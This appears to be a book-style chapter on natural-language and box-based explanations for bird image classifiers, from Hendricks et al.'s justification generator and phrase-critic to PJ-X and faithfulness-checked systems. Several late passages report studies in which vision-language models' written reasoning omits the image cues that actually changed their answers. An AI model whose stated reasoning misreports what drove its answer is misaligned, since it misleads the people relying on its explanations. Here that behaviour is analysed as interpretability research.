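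The other method, counterfactual visual explanations, is for contrastive questions. It finds the regions that, when exchanged between the feature maps of two photographs, would change the classification from one species to the other. For a grebe and an albatross, a sensible answer would exchange the eyes. Hesse and colleagues tested it on pairs of birds in the same pose that differed in a single part, so one good exchange should have been enough. On average, it proposed 1.65 exchanges between regions with no part in common. When the birds differed in about four parts, the number rose to 2.75. In one example, the method exchanged the area around one bird's eye with the other bird's neck.

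## Generated sentences that justify a bird's species

The heatmaps in these tests can mark a grebe's eye but can't convey that the eye is red. In March 2016, Hendricks and colleagues posted a paper on what they believed was the first system to justify a deep network's classifications in sentences. It combines a bird classifier with a text generator.

The classifier is a CNN trained on CUB that identifies the right species in 84% of photographs. It passes the generator its predicted label and 8,192 image features, the numbers it computes just before the class scores, which summarise the whole photograph. The generator consists of two LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time and keep a memory of the words so far. The first LSTM takes in the previous word. The second combines the first one's output with the image features and the label, and computes a probability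 for every word in the vocabulary. The program picks the next word at random, weighted by these probabilities, feeds it back into the first LSTM, and repeats until it picks a marker that ends the sentence.

The generator receives each species label as a set of numbers summarizing how people describe that species. To get these numbers, Hendricks and colleagues first trained a language model on human descriptions of the birds, then averaged its internal state over the descriptions of each species. They expected this to help the generator with ambiguous details, such as whether a patch of red is an eye or an eyebrow.

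Each explanation begins with a fixed phrase such as "This is a western grebe because", and the network generates only what follows. The word "because" therefore appears whether or not the features in the sentence influenced the classification.

### Matching people's words and identifying the species

The generator has two training aims. The first, the relevance loss, is to reproduce the sentences that people wrote about each photograph:

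$$L_R = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\left(w_t \mid w_{<t};\, I, C\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words in a human sentence, $w_t$ is word number $t$, $w_{<t}$ stands for the words before it, $I$ is the photograph and $C$ the species. Training averages this loss over a batch of examples. At each position, the generator receives the human sentence so far and pays a penalty that depends on the probability it gave to the next human word. If that word is "red", a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 costs 3.00. (The 2016 paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but minimising it would then make the human words less likely. In their 2018 paper on grounding, Hendricks and colleagues call it the standard cross-entropy loss, which has the sign.)

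This loss doesn't favour informative sentences. "This is a white bird with grey wings" is a valid description, but it fits several species. So the researchers added a reward for sentences that identify the species. They trained a separate LSTM to guess the species from a human sentence alone, without the photograph, and then kept its weights fixed. The reward for a generated sentence $\tilde{w}$ is the probability that this text classifier gives to the correct species:

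$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w})$$

Training minimises the relevance loss minus the average reward, with a constant $\lambda$ that sets the balance between them:

$$L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right]$$

The text classifier gives "red-winged blackbird" a score of 0.99 for a human sentence about a mostly black bird with a little red and yellow in its wing. But it identified the species from only 22% of the human sentences it had not trained on, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species. The researchers suggest that many human sentences leave out the species' distinctive features. For example, people don't always mention the bronzed cowbird's striking red eyes.

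The formula for the reward does not include the photograph $I$, so a sentence about a western grebe gets the same reward for mentioning a "red eye" whether the eye is open or closed. Only the relevance loss ties the words to the particular photograph.

### Why sampled words block ordinary training

Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. This doesn't work for the reward, because the text classifier needs a finished sentence, and the program builds that sentence by drawing whole words, which leaves no slope to follow back to the weights. If a small change in the weights raises the probability of "red" from 0.200 to 0.201, the program will almost always draw the same word as before, and the reward won't change. Occasionally it will draw a different word, and the reward will jump.

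Hendricks and colleagues got round this with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The reward of one drawn sentence has no useful gradient, but the average reward over all possible sentences does, because it depends on their probabilities, which change smoothly. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$,

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R_D(\tilde{w})] = \sum_{\tilde{w}} R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla p(\tilde{w}) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla \log p(\tilde{w})\right]$$

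The right-hand side is again an average, so the program can estimate it by drawing a sentence, scoring it, and making it more likely in proportion to its reward. The full gradient for one drawn sentence is

$$\nabla L_R - \lambda\, R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla \log p(\tilde{w})$$

In a made-up example, the generator chooses one word, "red" with probability 0.2 or "black" with probability 0.8. The reward is 0.6 for "red" and 0.1 for "black", so the average reward is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. Raising the probability of "red" by 0.01 adds 0.005 to this average, so the true slope is 0.5. A single draw gives a poor estimate of the slope, either 0.6/0.2 = 3 for "red" or −0.1/0.8 = −0.125 for "black". Over many draws, the estimates average 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.5, the true slope.

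Later caption systems made the estimates less noisy. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) subtracts the reward of the sentence the generator would produce at test time from each sampled sentence's reward. If that test-time sentence is "black" in this example, the two estimates become 2.5 and 0, which still average 0.5 but are closer together.

### Five models compared

The researchers trained five versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The description model gets only the photograph. The definition model gets only the label, so it writes the same sentence for every bird of a species. The explanation model gets both and trains with the reward. The other two are the explanation model without the reward ("explanation-label") and without the label ("explanation-discriminative").

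Two photographs of downy woodpeckers show the difference between a definition and an explanation. The definition model described both birds as having a white breast, black wings and a red spot on the head. Many downy woodpeckers have that spot, but the second bird does not. The explanation model mentioned a red spot on the crown only for the first bird, and described the second as having a black and white striped head. A description, by contrast, can fit the image without identifying the species. "Nearly all black with a short pointy bill" is true of a bronzed cowbird, but it omits the red eye that distinguishes the species.

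METEOR counts the words, including synonyms, that a generated sentence shares with the human sentences for the same photograph. CIDEr counts shared phrases and gives more weight to rare ones. Class similarity is a CIDEr score computed against the human sentences for all photographs of the species. Class rank is the position of the correct species when all 200 species are ordered by this similarity. For the expert rank, bird watchers ranked the five sentences from best (1) to worst (5).

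| Model | Input | Reward | METEOR | CIDEr | Class similarity | Class rank | Expert rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Label | No | 27.9 | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Description | Photograph | No | 27.7 | 42.0 | 35.30 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Explanation-label | Both | No | 28.1 | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | Photograph | Yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
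| Explanation | Both | Yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The explanation model scores best in every column. Most of its lead in CIDEr comes from the reward, which added 9.9 points without the label and 12.0 with it, while the label added 2.7 points without the reward and 4.8 with it. The reward for naming the species also brings sentences closer to what people wrote about a particular photograph, perhaps partly because both CIDEr and the reward favour rare phrases. METEOR, which does not favour rare phrases, rose by only 1.1 points.

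The definition model scored higher than the description model on CIDEr without receiving a photograph. In the conference version of the paper, Hendricks and colleagues also trained a definition model with the reward. It reached a CIDEr of 51.7, a class similarity of 48.8 and a class rank of 15.5. Its CIDEr score was about two thirds of the way from the description model's to the full explanation model's. Birds of one species mostly look alike, so a stock sentence about the species will usually match what people wrote about any one of them. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the generator relies closely on the photograph.

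The researchers also report that their text classifier recognised the species from 59.13% of the explanation model's sentences, against 22.32% for the description model. They rightly left this figure out of the table, because they had trained the generator to raise it. It is still striking, since the classifier recognised the species from only 22% of sentences written by people. The generator receives the label, so it can learn whichever phrases the classifier associates with a species, even ones a person would not find distinctive. The class rank is a fairer test, and the correct species ranked 13th out of 200 on average. That is far better than chance, but a reader with only the sentence would often be left with several candidates.

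Closely related species are the hardest to tell apart in a generated sentence. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the 2016 generator justified "blue-winged warbler" by a yellow body, a black wing and a pointy black beak, a description that also fits a common yellowthroat. To explain why the bird is not a yellowthroat, the 2018 method collects the phrases that the 2016 generator uses for yellowthroats, finds one that doesn't match the photograph, and negates it. The resulting explanation is that this is not a common yellowthroat because it does not have a black face.

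With the best checker, people mentioned the supposedly missing feature in their descriptions of the same photograph 7.4% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the phrase was picked at random. The true error rate could be higher, because people don't mention everything they see.

### What the bird watchers' ranking is worth

Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five models' sentences for 91 randomly chosen photographs. Equally good models would each have an average rank of 3.0, and the best model's was 2.78. If the rankings had been random, a model's average would typically differ from 3.0 by about 0.15, so the lead is small.

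Hendricks and colleagues give no margin of error, but their mean ranks allow a rough check with a Friedman test, which measures whether the ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Even if we generously assume that the two watchers produced 182 independent rankings, the test statistic is 8.5, just below the 9.5 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With 91 rankings, it is 4.2. The result leans towards the full model but doesn't establish that experts prefer it.

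The March preprint names the description model as the runner-up, but its own table puts the definition model second, at 2.92, and the description model fourth. The conference version corrects the text. The error matters because the definition model generated its sentences without any photograph. The experts ranked all three models that received the label above the two that did not. The explanation-discriminative model, which had the reward but not the label, came last, although it had beaten the description model on every automatic score. The gaps are too small to support a firm conclusion, but if anything they suggest that the experts preferred sentences typical of the species.

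That would be a reasonable preference, since the question was which sentence best explained why the bird belongs to its species. The ranking therefore measures how plausible the sentences are, not how faithful they are.

A second experiment, which appears only in the conference version, tested whether the sentences help people identify a bird. Online workers read a generated sentence and chose which of two photographs it belonged to. The researchers used 200 photographs, one per species, with five workers each, and counted a success when at least four chose correctly. The success rate was 56% with explanations and 52% with descriptions. Guessing would succeed about 19% of the time, so both kinds of sentence clearly helped. The difference between them is eight photographs, which chance could easily produce.

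### The painted bunting test

In the preprint, Hendricks and colleagues separated the influence of the label from that of the photograph. They took photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, and generated a sentence for each photograph under each of the three labels. When they gave the oriole the label of the painted bunting, a very colourful bird, the generator described a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat. The sentence about the cliff swallow also mentioned colours that were not in the photograph.

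The researchers conclude that some labels strongly influence the sentence, but they also see a sign of visual evidence, since red and yellow are close to the oriole's yellow-orange. This second conclusion is hard to accept because one of the other two photographs got exactly the same sentence under the bunting label. The third photograph got a different sentence, with a red belly and a blue head, so the image did have some effect, but not enough to prevent a false colour.

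One would expect this from the training. The label already carries a summary of how people describe painted buntings, the reward favours any phrase that identifies the species, and neither depends on the photograph. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (2017) acknowledges that earlier generators have no constraint to ensure that the attributes they mention are in the image. The phrase-critic, a model that checks a sentence's phrases against regions of the photograph, was an attempt to add one.

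The test changed the label by hand, but the generator also receives a wrong label whenever the classifier makes a mistake, which on CUB is about one photograph in six. Users most need a warning in these cases, and a sentence that takes its colours from the wrong label instead makes the mistake sound well supported.

Much larger systems have a similar weakness. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) asked vision-language models to count features in altered pictures of familiar things, such as the stripes in an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe added. The models averaged 17.05% accuracy because they tended to answer from what they had memorised about the original. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) looks for the cause by tracing how predictions from the language part of such a model can override the picture.

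### Could the sentence reveal that the classifier used the water?

If a classifier recognises grebes by the water around them, this generator could arguably never reveal that, because it learned to write from people's descriptions of birds.

*Learning Deep Representations of Fine-grained Visual Descriptions* supports this argument, since it instructed workers not to describe the background. Some workers probably mentioned water anyway, but a generator trained on their sentences will give the word a low probability. The reward does little to raise that probability, because the text classifier was trained on the same kind of sentence. Both training objectives therefore push the generator towards mentioning necks, beaks and eyes. If one image classifier relied on the eye and another on the water, and both predicted "western grebe", the generator would probably write much the same sentence for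 each.

The argument's conclusion is right, but the cause it gives is wrong. If the workers had described the background in detail, the generator would have learned to mention water whenever the photograph contained it, even when explaining an image classifier that ignored water. The relevance loss compares the generator's words with people's words, and the reward depends on a text classifier's prediction. Neither measures what the class score depends on, so a mention of water would still not be evidence about the image classifier.

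"Never" is also slightly too strong, because a user who saw many errors in the sentences might suspect that the classifier was ignoring the bird. The generator works from the bird classifier's features. If those contained nothing about the bird's head, the generator could only guess the details from the label, and it would give every downy woodpecker a red spot. But such errors would not point to the water, and the painted bunting test shows that the label alone can cause them.

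Hendricks and colleagues can reasonably reply that they aimed at justification for non-experts. Their 2018 paper on counterfactual explanations states that the text is "not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process" of the network. A sentence about the red eye can help a beginner even if the classifier relied on the water in the image, as long as the bird is a grebe and its eye is red.

However, the reply covers less than the papers promise. The conference version suggests that explanations could help people understand a network's mistakes, and both versions say that users are more likely to trust a system that can justify its predictions. But people can't understand a mistake without knowing what caused it. And if a sentence cites a grebe's red eye when the classifier relies on the water, trust based on that sentence would be misplaced, because the classifier may fail on a grebe photographed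 on land. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations and warns that tuning explanations to human evaluations could build people's cognitive biases into them. That risk clearly applies to a generator that imitates human sentences and whose makers test it by asking people which sentence is best.

A justification may reveal little about a mistake, as one of the conference paper's examples shows. The classifier mistook a Laysan albatross for a cactus wren, and the generator described a brown and white spotted bird with a long pointed beak. The word "spotted" would be a clue to the error if it came from the image features, but it could equally have come from the label, since cactus wrens are spotted. Running the generator again on the same features with the label "Laysan albatross" would help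 to identify the source. If "spotted" still appeared, it probably came from the features.

### Text that can name the background

A text explanation can expose a background cue if its method measures the effect of each phrase on the class score. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, present such a method, called FaithTrace. It first fits a linear map from the classifier's features to those of CLIP, which makes it possible to compare them with text. For each candidate phrase $t$, it then finds the direction $\hat{v}_t$ in which the classifier's features $z$ would have to move to match the phrase better. Finally, it computes how quickly the class score rises in that direction:

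$$\text{influence}(t) = \nabla_z S_c(z)^{\top}\, \hat{v}_t$$

A made-up classifier could compute its grebe score as one times a "neck" feature plus three times a "water" feature. If the phrase "white neck" points along the first feature and "open water" along the second, their influences are 1 and 3, so the explanation is "open water". How people usually describe birds doesn't affect the ranking, but it may affect the 130 candidate phrases that a language model and a vision-language model write for each prediction.

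In one example, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron. FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", with an influence of 0.059. Two earlier methods returned "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", both with influences slightly below zero. Most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the classifier may well have learned to use the habitat.

The general results are less convincing than this example. On a ResNet-50, the top phrase had a negative influence for 3.6% of photographs with FaithTrace and for 25.4% with the best earlier method. But FaithTrace chooses its phrases by the same quantity that the comparison measures, so it was almost certain to do better. The directions are also somewhat doubtful, because CLIP learned from captions in which herons and wetlands presumably often appear together. The direction for "wetland habitat" may therefore partly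 represent the heron itself. Putting the jay on a different background and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

Vision-language models can both name a bird and explain the answer, so they don't need a separate generator, but their explanations often omit the cue that decided the answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) added misleading cues to questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint that named an answer, and others were in the image, such as a thicker box around one object. When a cue changed the answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning named the cue as a factor. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning named text cues fairly often and image cues less often. The other models almost never named either kind. Tests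 on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds that can mislead a classifier, gave similar results.

*Beyond What They Say* (November 2026) finds the same imbalance in Qwen2.5-VL, a model from early 2025. On questions about polygons, the model chose a wrong answer 49 times when misleading cues in both the text and the image favoured it. Its explanation mentioned only the text cue in 35 of those cases and acknowledged the image cue in only eight.

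## Sentences whose phrases are tied to boxes

The 2016 generator could wrongly describe an oriole as having a red belly because nothing checked its words against the photograph. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks et al., 2018) adds this check with a phrase-critic, which samples many sentences from the unchanged generator and keeps the one whose phrases best fit the photograph. Each phrase also gets a bounding box, so a reader can see which part of the photograph "red beak" is supposed to describe.

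### From 100 sentences to one

The generator produces 100 sentences for a photograph labelled "cardinal". One may mention a red beak and a black face, and another may mention a black beak and a black face.

A rule-based program then cuts each sentence into attribute phrases. It looks for adjectives followed by a noun ("red and orange head") or a noun followed by a verb and an adjective ("feathers are speckled"). "This red bird has a red beak and a black face" becomes "red bird", "red beak" and "black face".

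Next, a grounding model finds a box for each phrase. It proposes many candidate boxes, compares the phrase with the visual features inside each one, and returns the best match and its score. It returns a box even if nothing in the picture matches. In one of the paper's non-bird examples, it placed a box for the phrase "an suitcase" at the side of a photograph that contained no suitcase.

Grounding scores are hard to compare across phrases. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. The phrase-critic learns to correct for this. An LSTM processes the phrases in order, each with its grounding score and the visual features of its box, and a small network turns the result into one relevance score $S_r$ for the sentence.

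The critic doesn't check grammar, and could give a high score to a sentence that mentions the same long neck twice. The system therefore discards sentences that the generator considers improbable before it picks the one with the highest relevance:

$$S = \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_i \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i}) > -5\right] S_r$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, the formula gives a discarded sentence a score of 0, which would rank it above any sentence with a negative score, and most of the paper's bird examples have negative scores. The procedure in the text avoids this problem by discarding sentences before ranking the rest.

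The cut-off is also quite strict. With natural logarithms, −5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.7% for the whole sentence, so at most 148 different sentences per photograph could pass. The critic can therefore only select among phrasings to which the generator already assigns a relatively high probability.

### Training on flipped attributes

To learn what a badly fitting sentence looks like, the critic needs false examples. Sentences about other birds turned out to be poor ones. Many were so different that they taught the critic little, and others were true of the photograph by accident. Hendricks and colleagues instead took a correct sentence and flipped some of its attributes, for instance "yellow belly" to "yellow beak" or "red head" to "black head". They made ten false sentences for each photograph and trained the critic on pairs of one true and one false sentence, with this ranking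 loss:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\left(0,\; S_r^{\text{false}} - S_r^{\text{true}} + 1\right)$$

The loss is zero once the true sentence outscores the false one by at least 1. In the published version, a sentence describing a cardinal with a red beak scores 2.05, and the same sentence with a black beak instead scores 1.02. As a training pair, they would have a loss of zero because the gap is 1.03. If the scores were reversed, the loss would be 2.03, and training would raise the true sentence's score and lower the false one's.

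Flipping a colour is fairly safe, since a red beak is rarely also black. Flipping the part is riskier because some birds with a yellow belly also have a yellow beak, and for them the training treats a true phrase as false.

The critic performs better than the grounding model's scores alone. The researchers also trained and tested it on FOIL, a set of captions for everyday photographs in which some captions have one wrong word. The critic judged 87.0% of captions correctly, compared with 56.7% for a cut-off on the average grounding score. It identified the wrong word in 73.7% of cases, compared with 39.8% using the grounding scores. But some of these errors are obvious without the picture, such as a girl "riding a glove", so part of the gain may come from the text alone.

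### More correct sentences, but hardly more correct phrases

For the main test on birds, the researchers sampled 2,000 test photographs and asked online workers whether each phrase was true of the picture. A phrase counted as correct if at least two of three workers agreed, and a sentence counted only if all its phrases were correct. The paper's table and its text give different figures for sentences:

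| How the sentence was chosen | Correct phrases | Correct sentences, table | Correct sentences, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most fluent | 76.64% | 52.10% | 51.49% |
| Highest average grounding score | 76.32% | 49.85% | 47.74% |
| Phrase-critic | 77.96% | 61.97% | 59.67% |

The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. The critic's lead over the most fluent sentence is 9.9 points in the table and 8.2 in the text, and with 2,000 photographs, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points.

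The gain in correct phrases is only 1.3 points. In an early test on 100 photographs, reported in the 2017 extended abstract, the gain in correct attributes was larger, at 6 points (85% against 79%).

Hendricks and colleagues suggest that whole sentences improved more because the critic learned to compare whole sentences. The percentages would also fit a critic that prefers sentences with fewer phrases. If each phrase has an independent 77% chance of being right, a sentence with two phrases is fully correct 59% of the time and one with three phrases 46% of the time. This preference would thus raise the sentence score without making any phrase more reliable.

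Workers judged only whether the phrases were true, not whether they identified the species. For a common raven, the critic chose a sentence about an all-black bird with black feet and a black beak, which also describes a crow. For an eared grebe, it chose "bright orange eyes", although the most fluent sentence mentioned red eyes. The researchers call red eyes the species' most important property. Orange may have suited that photograph better, but the example shows how describing the image accurately can conflict with identifying the species.

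### How well the boxes fit

Hendricks and colleagues tested the boxes by counting how often CUB's annotated point for a part fell inside the box for the phrase naming that part. They also measured the distance from that point to the box's centre.

| Part | Point in box, most fluent | Point in box, grounding model | Point in box, phrase-critic | Distance, grounding model | Distance, phrase-critic |
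|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 93.50% | 94.30% | 95.88% | 22.66 | 23.74 |
| Head | 58.74% | 60.60% | 74.06% | 46.31 | 20.26 |
| Belly | 65.58% | 65.40% | 66.65% | 52.69 | 52.75 |
| Eye | 55.11% | 60.78% | 56.72% | 57.55 | 69.83 |

The same grounding model drew all the boxes, and the critic can only choose a sentence with different phrases. Its large improvement on heads therefore means that it chose head phrases that the grounding model could place well.

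The critic scored about 4 points lower on eyes than the plain grounding model, and its boxes were further off centre. The researchers say the critic's sentences described the eyes more accurately. For the eared grebe, the plain grounding model selected a sentence describing the bird as having both "a white eye and a red eye". The box was in the right place, but the two descriptions couldn't both be true. A well-placed box is therefore weak evidence that the adjective is right, which matters because colour often distinguishes the species.

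The point test is also lenient, because a box around the whole bird would contain every part. The distances help identify such boxes, and they suggest that many of the eye boxes were either very loose or in the wrong place.

Online workers also compared explanations with and without boxes. They found the version with boxes more informative in 41.9% of cases, saw no difference in 49.3%, and preferred the version without boxes in the remaining 8.8%. The question measures how plausible and useful the boxes seem, and a box in the wrong place could still seem informative.

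Some of the failures are easy to understand. For a photograph of a black-beaked northern flicker holding a red fruit, the critic chose a sentence about a "red beak". The most fluent sentence for that photograph had mentioned a speckled belly and a long pointy bill, so the check introduced an error. For a pigeon guillemot, the words "red feet" were correct but the box missed the feet. For a pileated woodpecker clinging upright to a trunk, the neck box had the wrong orientation, perhaps because most birds in the photographs perch on horizontal branches.

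In the flicker example, the box is useful because a reader who looks at the marked beak sees the fruit next to it and can work out where "red" came from. But this reveals a mistake in the explanation only, since the classifier had named the species without using the phrase or the box.

### Why not another species

The critic can also identify the phrase that fits worst. In the paper's opening example, the system's explanation for why a bird is a cardinal is that it is red with a red beak and a black face. Its explanation for why the bird isn't a vermilion flycatcher, another red bird, is that the bird doesn't have black wings.

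As with the warbler and the yellowthroat, the system negates a phrase that describes the other species but not the bird in the photograph. It takes candidate phrases from an explanation of a similar-looking photograph of the other species and keeps the one with the lowest score. The system can also express the same evidence as a conditional, such as "If this bird had been a vermilion flycatcher, it would have had black wings."

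These sentences answer the contrastive question (why this class rather than another?) that an ordinary heatmap leaves open. For a learner with a field guide, "no black wings" is probably more useful than another list of red features. However, the procedure does not test whether black wings would have changed the classifier's answer.

The workshop paper on counterfactual sentences, also by Hendricks and colleagues, tests only a text classifier, not the bird classifier, so it does not fill this gap. When the researchers added the missing feature to the bird's own explanation as if it were present, the text classifier's accuracy at guessing the species fell from 54.4% to 36.6%. But adding a randomly chosen phrase from the other species' explanations already reduced it to 39.5%, so choosing a phrase absent from the photograph accounts for only about 3 points of the drop. One could test the bird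 classifier by recolouring the cardinal's wings and checking whether the flycatcher score rises.

The region-swapping method that Hesse and colleagues later tested on computer-drawn birds is tied more closely to the classifier, because it looks for regions that would change the classification if they were swapped. It produces no text, but *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) reports that people learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw these regions as well as training examples. *SCOUT* (2020) tightened the experiment by darkening everything outside the highlighted regions, so that learners couldn't rely on the rest of the photograph.

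### The boxes come from a separate model

The main objection to the phrase-critic concerns where the boxes come from. For a phrase $A$, the box is

$$\hat{R}(A) = \arg\max_{R}\; g(A, R)$$

where $R$ runs over the candidate boxes in the photograph and $g$ is the grounding model's matching score. Its makers trained the grounding model on Visual Genome, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled regions. The bird classifier's weights and class score appear nowhere in the formula.

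The classifier supplies the label and the image features, so it can affect which sentences the generator proposes, but not where the box for a given phrase is drawn. If one classifier recognised cardinals by the beak and another by the bird feeder in the background, both would get the same box for "red beak". Replacing a classifier's weights with random numbers would also leave that box unchanged, so the boxes fail the random-weight test by design. A box drawn from a CAM may be a poor summary of what the classifier used, but it is at least derived from the classifier.

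Hendricks and colleagues call their explanations "rationalizations" and don't claim that they show how the classifier reached its decision. But a picture with a label, the word "because" and a rectangle round the beak will suggest to most people that the system recognised the bird by its beak.

The check may even make a wrong label more convincing, because the critic picks whichever of the 100 justifications for that label best fits the photograph. The user then sees true statements and well-placed boxes supporting the wrong label. A low score for the best sentence could in principle serve as a warning, but scores for the paper's examples of good explanations range from −7.5 to −14.5, so it isn't obvious what threshold to use.

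Yamauchi and colleagues give an example of why a phrase that fits an image may not explain its classification. For a photograph of a brambling with seeds on the ground, two earlier methods that use CLIP to match words to images returned "birdseed" and "feeding on ground". Both phrases fit the image, and a grounding model could presumably draw an accurate box around the seeds. FaithTrace, which ranks phrases by their effect on the class score, returned "orange mottled plumage".

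Taking the regions from the classifier itself does not fully solve the problem either. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) examined transformers that classify birds by adding up evidence from image regions. Transformers mix information between regions, so the evidence credited to a beak may come from the rest of the picture. When they processed each region alone, accuracy on CUB fell by 33 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of that drop may reflect the unfamiliar input, since retraining recovered part of it. In a more direct test, they painted over a part, and the existing models still credited it with 75% to 95% of its original evidence.

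### A model that answers, justifies and points

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes PJ-X (Pointing and Justification Explanation), a system designed to both justify its answer in writing and highlight part of the picture. It answers questions about everyday photographs, such as whether a meal is healthy, or names one of 397 human activities. PJ-X was not built for birds, but it is the clearest early test of whether each form of explanation improves the other.

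The researchers first collected reasons from workers. Unlike the workers who described the birds in CUB, these workers knew the activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". Other workers marked the regions that best justified the answer, and the researchers used those regions only for evaluation.

PJ-X starts from a CNN's feature maps on a 14 by 14 grid. Its answering part gives each cell a weight, adds up the weighted features, and chooses an answer. The explanation part takes that answer, the picture and any question, and computes a new set of weights $\alpha(x,y)$ that sum to one. These weights are the "pointing" heatmap. An LSTM then writes the justification from the question, the answer and the weighted sum

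$$v = \sum_{x,y} \alpha(x,y)\, f(x,y)$$

where $f(x,y)$ stands for all the feature-map responses at one cell. Nobody shows the model where to point. Training adjusts the weights only so that the sentences come closer to the human ones.

By the paper's measures, each form helped the other:

| Measure | Questions, without the other form | Questions, with it | Activities, without the other form | Activities, with it |
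|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences at least as good as a human one | 40.1% | 45.1% | 21.4% | 38.2% |
| CIDEr, correct answer supplied | 66.3 | 73.4 | 33.3 | 58.7 |
| CIDEr, model's own answer | 63.6 | 71.3 | 16.9 | 22.0 |
| Heatmap's rank correlation with human regions | 0.221 | 0.342 | 0.010 | 0.393 |

The top three rows compare sentences from a model without pointing and one with it. Pointing improves the sentences, but part of the gain depends on supplying the correct label. For activities, pointing added 25 points of CIDEr when the model was given the correct label, and only 5 when it had to use its own. Pointing also gives the text generator better access to the details of the picture, which would help it even if nobody looked at the heatmap.

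The last row compares two different heatmaps. The "without" figures come from the heatmap of the answering part, which was trained only to answer, and the "with" figures come from the new pointing heatmap, which was trained on people's sentences. For activities, the answering part's heatmap had almost no correlation with the regions people marked, and on a second measure it did worse than a heatmap spread evenly over the picture. Yet its weights determine which features the answer is based on, while the pointing heatmap plays no part in choosing the answer. PJ-X therefore shows people the heatmap that better matches the regions they marked, rather than the one closer to the actual decision. This makes the explanation more plausible, but possibly less faithful.

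In a final experiment, people guessed whether the model had answered correctly. They saw the picture, the question if there was one, and the correct answer, but not the model's answer. Half of the model's answers were correct. Without an explanation, people guessed right 57.5% of the time on questions and 51.5% on activities. These figures rose to 61.5% and 76.5% with text from the model without pointing, and to 70.0% and 80.5% with the full explanation.

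These gains are large because PJ-X writes its justification for the answer it has given, so the text tends to reveal that answer. If the sentence describes a person vacuuming and the correct activity is something else, the model was wrong. Displaying the model's answer would have made the task trivial. The experiment shows that the explanations are consistent with the model's answers, including the wrong ones, but not that they reveal how the model reached those answers.

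### Tying the words to what the model used

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, called PJ-X's output "post hoc justification". They argued that an explanation should refer to objects that influenced the decision, and contrasted this with the phrase-critic, which filters out sentences that don't fit the image.

Wu and Mooney's system first splits the picture into objects. Grad-CAM then estimates how much each object contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the probability that the text generator assigns to a human explanation. If the two sets of contributions differ too much, the system drops that explanation from the training data. For a question about a surfer, it would keep a sentence that depends on the surfer and drop one that depends mostly on the waves. About 30% of the human explanations failed the check by the end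 of training. Wu and Mooney acknowledge that some may have failed because the generator hadn't learned to connect the words to the right objects.

The new system scored 86.7 on CIDEr, compared with 71.3 for PJ-X, using about half as many training explanations. A version without any of these checks already scored 81.2, so most of that lead didn't come from faithfulness. In a fairer comparison with equal amounts of data, training on a random half of the explanations gave 83.4, filtering raised this to 85.1, and adding a reward for matching contributions raised it to 86.7. Improving faithfulness therefore didn't reduce fluency here. The method still works only at the level of whole objects, so it could show that a sentence and an answer both depend on the bird, but not that both depend on the red of its eye.

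Current vision-language models can name a bird, describe it and point to its parts, but not equally well, so a correct name doesn't guarantee a correct box even when one model supplies both. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-weight models on CUB, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models averaged 0.574 on attributes such as wing colour and 0.370 on questions about the location and visibility of body parts. Molmo2-8B was best at identifying a marked part but 15th at naming birds, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B was second at naming birds but 12th on body parts.

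Some models now draw a box and zoom in on it before they answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, replaced the enlarged region with a wrong one. On a test about small details in large photographs, the accuracy of two such models fell by only 1.05 and 1.64 percentage points. Inserting errors into the written reasoning lowered it by 13.09 and 8.20 points. The displayed box therefore contributed little to the answer, perhaps because the models could still find the detail in the original photograph.

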